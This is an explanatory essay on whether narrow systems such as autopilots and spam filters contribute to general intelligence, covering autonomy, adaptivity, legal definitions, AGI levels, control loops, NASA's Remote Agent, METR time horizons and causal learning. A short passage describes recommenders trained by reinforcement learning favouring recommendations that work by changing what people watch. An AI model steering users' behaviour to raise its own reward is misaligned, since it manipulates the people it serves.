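# Which capabilities of narrow autonomous systems would combine into general intelligence

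## The question and the two kinds of narrow system

A narrow system is a machine that does one task or a small family of related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of AGI, but most accept that a machine can excel at one task without being close to AGI.

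Aircraft autopilots and email spam filters are two familiar narrow systems with roughly opposite strengths. A simple autopilot compares the plane's heading and altitude with the values the pilot chose, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. It does this without anyone directing each movement, but it doesn't learn from experience, so it follows the same rule on its thousandth flight as on its first. Developers train a spam filter on thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. The filter learns the patterns that separate them, and generally improves with more examples. But it has no plan and no influence over what it sees. It can't choose which messages arrive or write to a suspicious sender to find out more.

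The autopilot acts without learning, while the spam filter learns but hardly acts. Are they partial precursors of general intelligence? Would a machine with both abilities be general, and if not, what else would it need?

### Two abilities, four kinds of machine

The autopilot is autonomous, meaning that it acts toward a goal without step-by-step human direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Definitions* (2020), a short glossary from the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that autonomy in this field does not mean self-government, as it does in politics or biology. Its example is a hospital delivery robot that finds its own way through busy corridors to a goal it did not set. People still dispute whether a general system would have to set its own goals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay against building AGI, distinguishes agency, which is taking actions in pursuit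 of goals, from self-direction, which is developing goals of one's own.

The spam filter has adaptivity, meaning that its behaviour changes as a result of experience or data. The change is in its policy, the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Engineers wrote the autopilot's policy by hand. In a neural network, the policy is encoded in the weights, which Aguirre describes as billions or trillions of numbers. Training computes a score for how well the network does a task, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. After release, the weights usually stay fixed.

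In symbols, a = π_w(h), where h is everything the system has observed so far, w is the weights, π_w is the policy they define and a is the action. A gust of wind changes h, so the autopilot responds with a different a, but the policy stays the same. Training changes the policy by changing w.

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including after a given action. A spam filter only predicts a label for a message. A chess program can work out the board position after each legal move, because the rules of chess give it a perfect model of a very small world.

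Crossing the two abilities gives four kinds of machine.

| | Does not learn | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not act** | Calculator | Spam filter |
| **Acts** | Autopilot, pre-programmed factory robot | Game player that uses reinforcement learning |

A calculator neither acts on its own nor learns, since each keystroke determines what it does and it does not change with use. The autopilot and the factory robot are fixed-policy systems, which act on their own while their rules or weights stay the same. Stanford HAI calls the factory robot "flexible, accurate, and consistent but not intelligent". The spam filter is a passive learner, which learns from data it did not choose and takes no actions to get more. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves, receives a reward signal such as a win or a loss, and shifts its policy toward the moves that brought more reward. A game-playing program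 trained this way both acts and learns. Its play produces the data it learns from, and what it learns changes how it plays.

The borders are soft. A spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder has, in a small way, done something.

### Training time and running time

The table also leaves out time. A driving system's developers may spend years training its networks on recorded and simulated driving, then install it in cars with the weights fixed. The system learns during those years, but during a single trip it is a fixed-policy system, in the same cell as the autopilot. It stays in that cell until a software update changes the weights. A Go program also moves to that cell if its developers freeze it before a match, because it can't learn from its opponent's play.

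The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make the same split between a "building" phase before release and a "use" phase after it, and allow that a property may be present in only one of them. Their example of learning from labelled data is a spam filter, which learns from marked emails while its developers build it and applies the patterns it found when in use. So during the use phase, a filter that nobody retrains strictly belongs in the same category as the calculator.

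Different parts of one machine can also fall into different cells. *Elements of AI* (2018), an online introductory course from the University of Helsinki, describes the self-driving car as a combination of search and planning to find a route, computer vision to spot obstacles, and decision-making under uncertainty. Route search need not involve learning, while modern computer vision depends on it. Whether the car learns therefore depends on which part is meant and over what period.

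In-context learning, in which a system adapts to information in its current input or notes without changing its weights, is harder to classify. A language model given three worked examples of an unfamiliar task may well do the fourth correctly. In the notation above, h has grown and w has not changed. Under the Commission's test for adaptation, an adapted system may give different results from before for the same inputs. Whether in-context learning passes this test depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the fourth problem, the model has adapted, because it would have answered differently without the examples. If the input is the whole text including the examples, the model has not adapted, because it always applies the same fixed rule to the same text. In-context learning does meet the broad definition of adaptivity as behaviour that changes with experience, but its effect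 disappears with the text unless something saves the notes.

### The same pair in textbooks and law

Teachers and governments had already chosen autonomy and adaptivity as the characteristic properties of AI. The University of Helsinki's *Course Description* (2018) for *Elements of AI* lists them first in its learning objectives, as "key concepts of AI". The course lesson acknowledges that researchers have no exact definition of AI and offers these two properties instead. Autonomy is the ability to perform tasks in complex environments without a user's constant guidance, and adaptivity is the ability to improve by learning from experience.

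The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation uses the same two properties, adaptivity and autonomy, to characterize AI, because each creates a different problem for regulators. Adaptivity makes a system's results hard to explain, because training finds patterns that people often cannot discern. Autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible, because some systems make decisions without anyone's express intent or continuing control. The government preferred describing AI by these properties to a rigid legal definition, which could quickly go out of date. The white paper describes AI systems as trained "once or continually", so a system trained only before release can still count as adaptive. A text-to-image generator, one of its case studies, counts because it learned from online content, whether or not it learns from its users.

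The European Union's AI Act treats autonomy and adaptiveness differently. Article 3 defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Under the European Commission's guidelines, which it approved in draft in February 2025 and issued in final form that July, the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, while autonomy is required. Adaptiveness is also narrower here than in the British text, since it covers only self-learning that changes behaviour while the system is in use. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026, but the definition is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July.

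These texts classify the two opening examples in some odd ways. A spam filter with fixed weights is adaptive on the British account but not on the European one. It is still an AI system under the Act, because it inferred from labelled data how to classify mail. It also passes the European test for autonomy, which requires only "some degree of independence of action". For the Commission, it is enough that a system produces an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified. That standard is much easier to meet than navigating hospital corridors, and if the table used it, the spam filter would move down into the row for machines that act.

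A simple autopilot probably isn't an AI system under the Act, however independently it operates in the air, because the Act does not cover programs that only execute rules people wrote. It lacks inference in the legal sense, which is the capacity to derive outputs or models from data or encoded knowledge. The Commission's distinction is hard to follow. Expert systems that reason from doctors' hand-encoded knowledge meet the definition. But the Commission's examples of what may fall outside it include a chess program that uses minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, although *Elements of AI* teaches minimax in a course on AI. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

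None of these definitions makes generality a condition of being AI. The Act brings generality in under a separate heading, for general-purpose models.

### Generality is a third property

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses its own moves and learned partly by playing against itself. It has both abilities in the table, autonomy and adaptivity, but it can only play Go. Combining the two is therefore not enough for general intelligence, at least not in a small enough world. *Elements of AI* adds that it is senseless to ask whether a chess program is more intelligent than a spam filter, because skill at one problem doesn't imply skill at another.

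The best-known attempt to measure this third property is Google DeepMind's framework in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023). It separates performance (how a system compares with people on a given task) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels. "Emerging" systems roughly match unskilled people. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. Under these levels, AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system, and the chatbots of 2024 were emerging general systems.

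The scale has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees, the fourth of which is success across most human cognitive domains. The scale's use of percentiles also causes difficulty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that how percentiles translate into levels still needs to be specified, and Aguirre doubts that "human level" means much when people differ so widely at any given kind of work.

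For the autopilot, the important disagreement is over whether autonomy is part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how people and a deployed system work together, so a system could reach a high level of AGI on their scheme while doing nothing until asked. Aguirre includes autonomy in the definition. He reads A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and applies the full name only to a system that is high on all three, a combination he regarded in March 2025 as unique to humans. He saw the AI systems of that time as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a limited scope. His definition suits his purpose because the dangers he writes about, replacement of people and loss of control, come from combining all three.

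The two schemes are more similar in practice than they look. Any realistic list of human intellectual work includes running a project or carrying an investigation through to the end, and a system that cannot act unsupervised for long will fail at those however the scheme classifies autonomy. A system can know how to do every step of a task and still be too unreliable to do the whole task alone. Aguirre calculates that if a task has twenty steps and every one must go right, a system that is 97% reliable at each step finishes the task only about half the time (0.97 to the twentieth power is 0.54).

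### Two meanings of general intelligence

The word "general" is also ambiguous, independently of the distinctions above. One meaning is breadth of useful work, measured by how many tasks on a fixed list the system can perform to a set standard. Morris and colleagues use the word in this sense, and so does the AI Act, which says a general-purpose model must competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Its description does not depend on how the model acquired its skills or whether it could learn another.

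The other meaning is efficiency in acquiring skills, measured by how much experience, in examples, attempts or hours, a system needs before it passes a task that is new to it. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* comes close to this meaning by defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, tests for this efficiency directly.

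Generality can mean breadth of skill or the ability to acquire new skills, and a system can have one without the other. A system with fixed weights might do ten thousand jobs at expert level but be unable to learn any more, which would make it general by breadth. Another might start out knowing almost nothing but master any new game in ten minutes, which would make it general by acquisition. It would be odd to call only one of them general.

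Many definitions require some of both. Aguirre's "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts, acquire new skills, and transfer its abilities to new domains. Morris and colleagues' framework also includes learning. According to *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, their general systems can learn how to learn new skills. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides AGI into a longer list of cognitive abilities.

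The importance of the spam filter's ability to learn during use depends on which meaning of general intelligence is chosen. If general intelligence means breadth, a machine could in principle do all its learning before release and then run as a fixed-policy system, like a vastly more capable autopilot, as long as none of the tasks on the list required it to learn on the job. If it means efficiency in acquiring skills, learning during use is what is being measured, and no number of finished skills can substitute for it. A language model with fixed weights might therefore count as nearly general when judged by the jobs it can do, but as quite limited when timed on a job it has never seen.

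## Systems that act without learning

Many times a second, an autopilot senses the plane's heading, compares it with the target, chooses a correction and makes it. The next reading shows how far the plane has turned. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action affects the choice of the next. A lawn sprinkler on a timer has no such loop, so it runs on schedule even when it is raining.

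A closed loop doesn't need a computer. The Watt governor, which kept early steam engines at a steady speed, was a pair of weighted arms that swung outward as the engine sped up, closing the steam valve. The loop also doesn't need to identify what caused an error. An autopilot responds only to the error itself, so it corrects for a gust in the same way as for a badly loaded wing.

If any of the four steps fails, the whole loop can fail. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary federal findings that Wheeler recounts in *Autonomy*, the car's software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it selected emergency braking. The car did not carry out that choice because Uber's engineers had disabled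 automatic emergency braking, fearing that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

### A controller that halves its error

A loop can also work exactly as its designers intended and still fail, if the conditions they assumed no longer hold. Take a controller that tries to remove half of the current error at each step. Write e for the error, u for the correction the controller orders, and b for the strength of the actuator, the part that does the moving. Then

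next e = e + b × u, with u = −e/2.

The designers assumed that the actuator's strength, b, is 1, so an error of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If the actuator becomes five times stronger, the controller still commands a correction of −4 for an error of 8, but the actuator delivers −20 and the error becomes −12. The next correction overshoots by even more.

| Step | Normal actuator | Five times stronger, fixed rule | Five times stronger, adaptive rule |
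|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 | −27 | −3 |

The adaptive controller in the last column does no better on its first step. It then compares the change it commanded, −4, with the change that occurred, −20, and calculates that b is 5. From then on it divides its commands by 5, and the error halves at each step again. One step is enough here only because nothing else disturbs the error. Real adaptive controllers have to combine many readings, because a gust can affect the readings in the same way as a change in the actuator.

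The fixed rule tolerates a range of actuator strengths. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − b/2, so the error shrinks for any b between 0 and 4. An actuator three times too strong (b = 3) makes the controller overshoot, but it still settles (8, −4, 2, −1). *Autonomy and adaptiveness* (Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter, 1994) describes feedback systems as able to tolerate a certain amount of error but unable to modify their own rules or criteria for success.

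### Planning with a model supplied in advance

A controller that always reduces its current error can't take a step that temporarily increases that error. Suppose a driver's destination is directly across a river and the only bridge is two miles behind the car. A rule that always shortens the distance to the destination would leave the car on the riverbank. A route planner finds the bridge because its developers gave it a map as its world model, and it can compare whole routes before the car moves.

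In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) give a standard description of this process, taken from the AI pioneer Allen Newell. A goal consists of the current state and a set of acceptable final states, and the system searches for a series of operations that leads from one to the other. They point out that this description suits some goals better than others. A child asked to wash the dishes in the sink has an achievable goal, which ends when the sink is empty. A maid who must keep clean dishes in the cupboard has a homeostatic goal, which never ends and becomes active again whenever the dishes run low. A plane that flies itself needs both kinds, since holding a heading is a homeostatic goal and reaching an airport is an achievable one.

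A planner can fail when its model is wrong. If a bridge has closed and the map doesn't show it, any route planned over that bridge will fail. The system can still recover if it checks the car's progress, detects that the road is blocked, marks the bridge as closed and plans a new route. Many practical systems that act without learning therefore combine a planner with a feedback loop that monitors progress.

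### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA built such a combination for a spacecraft too far away to steer in real time. In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technologies, nearly 100 million kilometres from Earth. A radio signal took more than five minutes each way. Ground staff normally ran such probes by sending long lists of commands to be carried out at set times. Remote Agent worked from goals, such as running the probe's ion engine and taking navigation pictures of asteroids, and produced the commands itself.

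The software had three parts. The planner started from the goals and the engineers' model of the spacecraft, which included rules about which activities couldn't happen at the same time. For example, Deep Space 1 couldn't keep its engine pointed along its course while it turned its camera toward an asteroid. The planner searched for a schedule that followed these rules and left some start times flexible. The executive turned each scheduled activity into detailed commands, sent them, and checked that they had worked.

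The third part, a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone, used a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails in various ways. It compared the sensor readings with the model's predictions. When they differed, it searched for the most likely set of faults that would explain the readings and looked for a repair. If no repair was available, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

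Engineers tested Remote Agent's response to faults by simulating them in flight. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, Remote Agent reactivated it. When a sensor gave false information, Remote Agent recognised the information as unreliable and ignored it. When a thruster appeared to be stuck off, Remote Agent switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft's orientation that did not need that thruster.

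Remote Agent also had one failure that the engineers had not staged. On 18 May, the day after the experiment began, it did not switch off the ion engine when its plan called for it. Part of the executive had checked for a signal, and the signal arrived just before that part started to wait for it, so it kept waiting. Ground staff stopped the experiment, found the cause and judged the error unlikely to recur. On 21 May they ran a shorter test that met the remaining objectives. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had found errors of the same kind in the executive with a program that checks the possible orderings of events. Livingstone could not help with the May failure because it modelled the spacecraft's hardware, and the fault was in Remote Agent's own software.

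Remote Agent did all this without learning. After the thruster fault, it updated its estimate of the spacecraft's condition and acted differently as a result. But its models and rules were still those its engineers had written, and Livingstone could identify only the faults that the engineers had described in advance.

### Language-model agents with fixed weights

Today's language-model agents are very different from Remote Agent, but they too usually act without learning, in the sense that their weights stay fixed. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's commands and returns the results as new input, which the model can use to choose its next command. The same model can perform better or worse depending on the harness.

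*State of AI at the dawn of 2021* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2021) compares training before release with evolution. A firefly can detect and catch its prey without learning how, because the ability evolved over many generations. The paper argues that a machine optimised in this way would always be limited compared with one that adapts as it runs. Fixed-weight systems have advanced considerably since then.

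The best-known measure of how far they have gone is the time horizon, devised by the evaluation organisation METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a few seconds (pick out the shell script from four file names) and some took eight hours or more (make a trading simulator thirty times faster). Then they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

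p = σ(β(log H − log T))

T is the time the task takes people, p is the agent's chance of success, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the equation gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H, the time horizon. When T equals H, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so H is the time people take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

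GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025, and the horizon doubled about every seven months in between. METR then began to run out of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 were eight hours or longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with this collection are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer. They found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but becoming harder to measure.

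The longest horizon that the January collection could measure reliably was 16 hours, or two working days for a skilled person. The horizon measures how long tasks take skilled people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. It is also an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR reports that on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about 2.7 to 4 hours.

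Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look too impressive, but not progress on tasks that take hours, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

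A larger doubt is how well the tasks represent other work. Most have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

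A side experiment by Kwa and colleagues suggests part of the reason. They gave outside contractors real repair jobs from METR's own code, and the contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. The maintainers were quicker largely because they had learned the code on the job. An agent that starts every task with the same weights and no notes can't build up that knowledge, so it stays in the contractors' position.

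### Changing behaviour without changing weights

Within a single task, though, such an agent does change its behaviour with experience. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 out of 31, while o1, a later model, had done so in 2 out of 32. Neither model's weights changed during a run, but the later one made better use of the record of its own attempts.

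The record can also hurt performance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early mistakes raised the error rate at later steps, at least in models that answered without first reasoning at length. The model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn when its reasoning mode was switched on.

In-context learning therefore blurs the category of fixed-policy systems. The adaptive controller, for example, uses a fixed formula to update its estimate of the actuator's strength. In the notation a = π_w(h), we can count the estimate as part of w and say that the controller learns, or count all its past readings as h and say that it applies one fixed policy to a growing history. The controller behaves the same way under either description. A language-model agent has the same structure, with text in place of the estimate.

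### Does autonomy require learning?

In the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns. They would therefore hesitate to call a machine like Remote Agent fully autonomous. One of their examples is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away while the beetle is carrying it, the beetle continues to the nest and goes through the motions of plugging it. Evolution built into its behaviour the assumption that it still has the ball, and when that assumption is false the behaviour is pointless.

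The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose account Wheeler summarises, also connects autonomy with learning. She sets three conditions, each a matter of degree. First, the agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, so two machines of the same design may come to respond differently to the same situation. Second, these mechanisms arise within the agent instead of coming from an outside designer. Third, the agent can reflect on these mechanisms and change them. Covrigaru and Lindsay, by contrast, list ten marks of autonomy that do not include learning. They ask only that a system need no further programming once it has started.

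A beetle that checked whether it was still holding the ball would avoid the mistake without learning, much as Remote Agent detected a stuck thruster, so the beetle is a weaker argument for learning than it first appears. Learning becomes necessary when checking isn't enough. The controller with the stronger actuator measured its error correctly at every step but still made it worse, because the rule that turned the error into a correction was wrong. Russell and Norvig have identified a real weakness, which limits the conditions in which a system can work alone. Describing it that way seems clearer than denying that Remote Agent was autonomous while it was flying a spacecraft.

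This test is hard to apply to language-model agents. Their developers did not write the agents' knowledge down rule by rule, but much of it came from text that other people wrote rather than from the agents' own actions.

### Whose goals?

Remote Agent got its goals from the people who ran the mission, and a language-model agent usually gets its goals from a user. In the 1990s the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished two kinds of autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy chooses how to pursue a goal that someone else has given it. An agent with motivational autonomy has its own goals and adopts other people's goals only when doing so serves its own. An employee who takes on a firm's projects to earn a living has both. Remote Agent had only executive autonomy, because it couldn't reject a goal for reasons of its own.

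Wheeler similarly considers self-driving cars autonomous only in a mild sense, because people hand over control to them within some domain. Full autonomy would require a machine to form its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience. He thinks this stronger kind is what people imagine when they worry about a superintelligence whose interests diverge from ours. Gaveau and colleagues, who take living organisms as their model, also say that autonomous systems must set their own goals.

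Covrigaru and Lindsay think no deterministic system can have truly new goals, because all its goals come in one way or another from its initial structure and its surroundings. They think autonomy depends on whether a system can choose among several independent goals, whoever set them. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema is acting autonomously, although neither goal is new. On this account, a chess program isn't autonomous, however well it plays, and neither is a simple autopilot, because each has only one goal.

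Executive autonomy is probably enough for intellectual work. A machine could carry out an investigation or manage a project for someone else, as most employees do, if it could work out the intermediate goals itself. Motivational autonomy matters more to whether people could still direct such a machine.

### What these systems contribute

A general system would need some kind of closed loop, because it would have to find out whether its actions had worked. A spam filter can label every message correctly without doing this. The quality of the feedback also seems to matter. Kwa and colleagues noticed that language-model agents struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback, or where they had to look for information they had not been given.

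Persistence toward a goal is harder to build than it looks. An autopilot keeps working at one task that never changes, but an agent on a long task has to pursue the main goal through many smaller ones and decide when an approach is hopeless. In Kwa and colleagues' sample of failed runs, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 out of 32 cases, compared with 8 out of 31 for GPT-4, although o1's failures came from harder tasks.

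Planning lets a system accept a temporary setback, such as driving away from the destination to reach a bridge. Monitoring detects when the world no longer matches the plan. It also produces the information a system would need to learn, which is the difference between what its model predicted and what happened. Remote Agent used that difference to find a broken part but did not change its models, while the adaptive controller used it to correct its estimate of the actuator.

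## Systems that learn without choosing what to do

A passive learner also compares its predictions with what happened and uses the difference to change its weights, but it does nothing else with its predictions. Language models acquire much of their knowledge this way.

### Learning from prediction errors

To train a passive learner, developers take an example from their data and hide part of it. The system gives a probability to each possible value of the hidden part. A formula called the loss compares this prediction with the true value and gives a number that is higher for worse predictions. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to more examples.

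Write x for the visible part, y for the true value of the hidden part, and p_w(y | x) for the probability that a system with weights w gives to that value. The usual loss over N examples is

L(w) = −(1/N) × [ln p_w(y₁ | x₁) + … + ln p_w(y_N | x_N)]

A system that gives the true value a probability of 1 has a loss of zero on that example. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Each training step is

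new w = w − η × (slope of L at w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A toy spam filter has one weight, w, which applies only to messages containing the word "prize". It gives such a message a probability σ(w) of being spam, where σ is the S-shaped function from the time-horizon formula. The weight starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. If the first message with the word is spam, the slope of the loss is σ(w) − 1, or −0.5, and with η = 1 the weight rises to 0.5. The filter now gives the next such message a 62% chance of being spam, and its loss on the first one has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. A genuine message containing the word would lower the weight. If 70% of messages with the word are spam, the average loss is lowest when the filter predicts 70%, and with smaller steps the weight settles near the value that gives this prediction.

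The same formula covers very different systems.

| System | Visible part (x) | Hidden part (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Text of a message | "Spam" or "not spam" |
| Video recommender | What a user has watched so far | The next video the user watches |
| Language model in pretraining | The text so far | The next word or piece of a word |

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of a language model's training. No one has to label the data, because the model learns to predict the next word, which the text already contains.

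### Recommenders change their own data

A recommender is only partly passive. Its predictions determine which videos people see, which limits what they can watch. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, but the recommender happens to rate one slightly higher and puts it at the top of the page. That video gets more views because of its position. When the developers retrain the system on the new records, the video looks more popular, and the system rates it higher still.

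The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar point about navigation apps in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Google Maps and Waze only display routes, but so many drivers follow them that the apps change the traffic they predict.

A recommender that only predicts the next video has these effects by accident, since nothing in its loss rewards them. If its developers switch to reinforcement learning, as Gwern reports that YouTube did, the system is no longer a passive learner. Training then favours whichever recommendations bring more reward, including those that work by changing what people watch.

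### Why prediction is not enough for choosing a treatment

A spam filter can accurately predict which emails will be labeled spam without any information about why people send it. Lacking causal information becomes a problem when someone uses a prediction to decide what to do. For example, a hospital might have records of 200 patients in which doctors gave a treatment mainly to the severe cases.

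| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points among severe cases and by 10 points among mild ones. Yet treated patients recover less often overall, 58% against 70%, because most of them were severely ill before treatment. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

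If the doctors had assigned the treatment by tossing a coin, about half of each group would have been severe cases. Recovery would then have been 70% with treatment (the average of 50% and 90%) and 55% without it (the average of 30% and 80%). In the standard notation, P(recovery | treated) is 58%, while P(recovery | do(treat)) is 70%. The "do" means someone sets the treatment from outside instead of observing who got it.

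A passive learner trained on these records without the severity column will predict 58% and 70%. Those predictions are right for patients whose doctors keep choosing as before. Ten times as many records from the same hospital would make the estimates more precise, but wouldn't move them toward 70% and 55%.

With the severity column, the learner could calculate the right answer by averaging the rates within each group, but it would need to know from something other than the table that this is the right calculation. If the doctors had instead assigned the treatment at random and recorded severity a week later, the same numbers would mean that the treatment had made many patients severely ill, and the correct comparison would be 58% against 70%.

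In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can learn only associations, however sophisticated the property. It therefore can't reason about actions and experiments. If he is right, no amount of pretraining could supply this part of general intelligence.

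### Active and passive kittens

A famous 1963 experiment seemed to support the idea that learning requires action. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair walked freely, while the other could not walk but was moved along by a mechanism linking it to the first, so both got equivalent views (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*). Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, and the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

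Held proposed that animals learn to use vision by relating their own movements to the changes in what they see. The passive kittens saw the changes but had not made the movements. In 1970 Hein and colleagues ran a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. If they had failed only because they were timid or reluctant to walk, they should have failed with both eyes.

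Later researchers doubted that movement was the important factor. Several groups repeated Held's related experiments, in which people adapted to distorted vision or hearing, and found no significant difference between active and passive movement. The kitten study was especially hard to replicate. In 1988 Walk and colleagues tested whether passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to distinguish depth without walking, while kittens exposed to similar light but with less to attend to did not.

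Bermejo and colleagues point out that even the kittens watching the cars were not entirely passive, because they could move their heads and direct their attention. They suggest treating activity as a matter of degree, with separate scales for starting, controlling and monitoring a movement. That seems right, and it makes the experiment weaker evidence about machines than people often assume. Attention is also a way of choosing data. And a passive kitten had no access to the active kitten's motor commands, whereas engineers can give a machine a complete record of another system's actions and their results.

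### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues trained neural networks on such records. They built a small simulated world with five variables, some of which affected others, and the connections were different in every episode. The player first had five steps to set variables and watch what changed, and was then told which variable to maximize. An expert program played many episodes, testing each variable in turn and then working out the best action. The networks learned only by predicting the expert's next action from the record so far, so they never tried actions of their own during training.

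In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own tests, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations. A second experiment had ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which five. The network learned to test only those five, including in combinations absent from its training.

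The network still had to act in a new world. When the researchers let it only observe, that was not enough. So passive training had taught the network a procedure for discovering causes, which it could follow later when it had the chance to act. It had not taught the network to infer causes from correlations, which would have contradicted the lesson of the hospital table.

Verbal explanations greatly affected what the networks learned. In another simulated world, the player earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, but had to find out which feature counted by transforming objects and testing them. The networks learned this more readily when they also had to predict explanations such as "the latent feature is shape". In one version of the task, the rewarded object was always unique in all three ways, so the networks could not tell from the rewards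 which feature counted. Networks trained to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by the feature explained.

The researchers also tried a text version on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. They gave it four worked examples in which the correct feature was always one of the same two, then tested it on a case where the third feature was correct. Chinchilla could discover the third feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

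This is a good reply to Pearl's general claim. A language model's training text includes reports of experiments and of people fixing faulty programs, and an experiment is still evidence about causes when the model learns of it from a report. But other people had to do those experiments, and a network trained only on the hospital's records would have none to imitate.

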